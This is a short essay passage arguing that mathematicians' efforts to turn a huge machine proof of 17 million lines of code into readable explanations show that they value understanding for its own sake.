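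Some of this anger concerns credit, jobs and the power of large companies, and would be just as reasonable if understanding had no value of its own. What mathematicians did next is better evidence of what they care about. After the October release, they organised seminars on individual results and wrote expositions. After the November proof, researchers began trying to turn 17 million lines of code into explanations a specialist could follow, although these could hardly make anyone more certain that the theorem is true. They may hope to find methods they can use elsewhere, and some will be thinking of their careers. A sceptic can explain much of the work by these motives, but to explain all of it he would have to believe that the researchers would lose interest if they learned that the methods had no other use.
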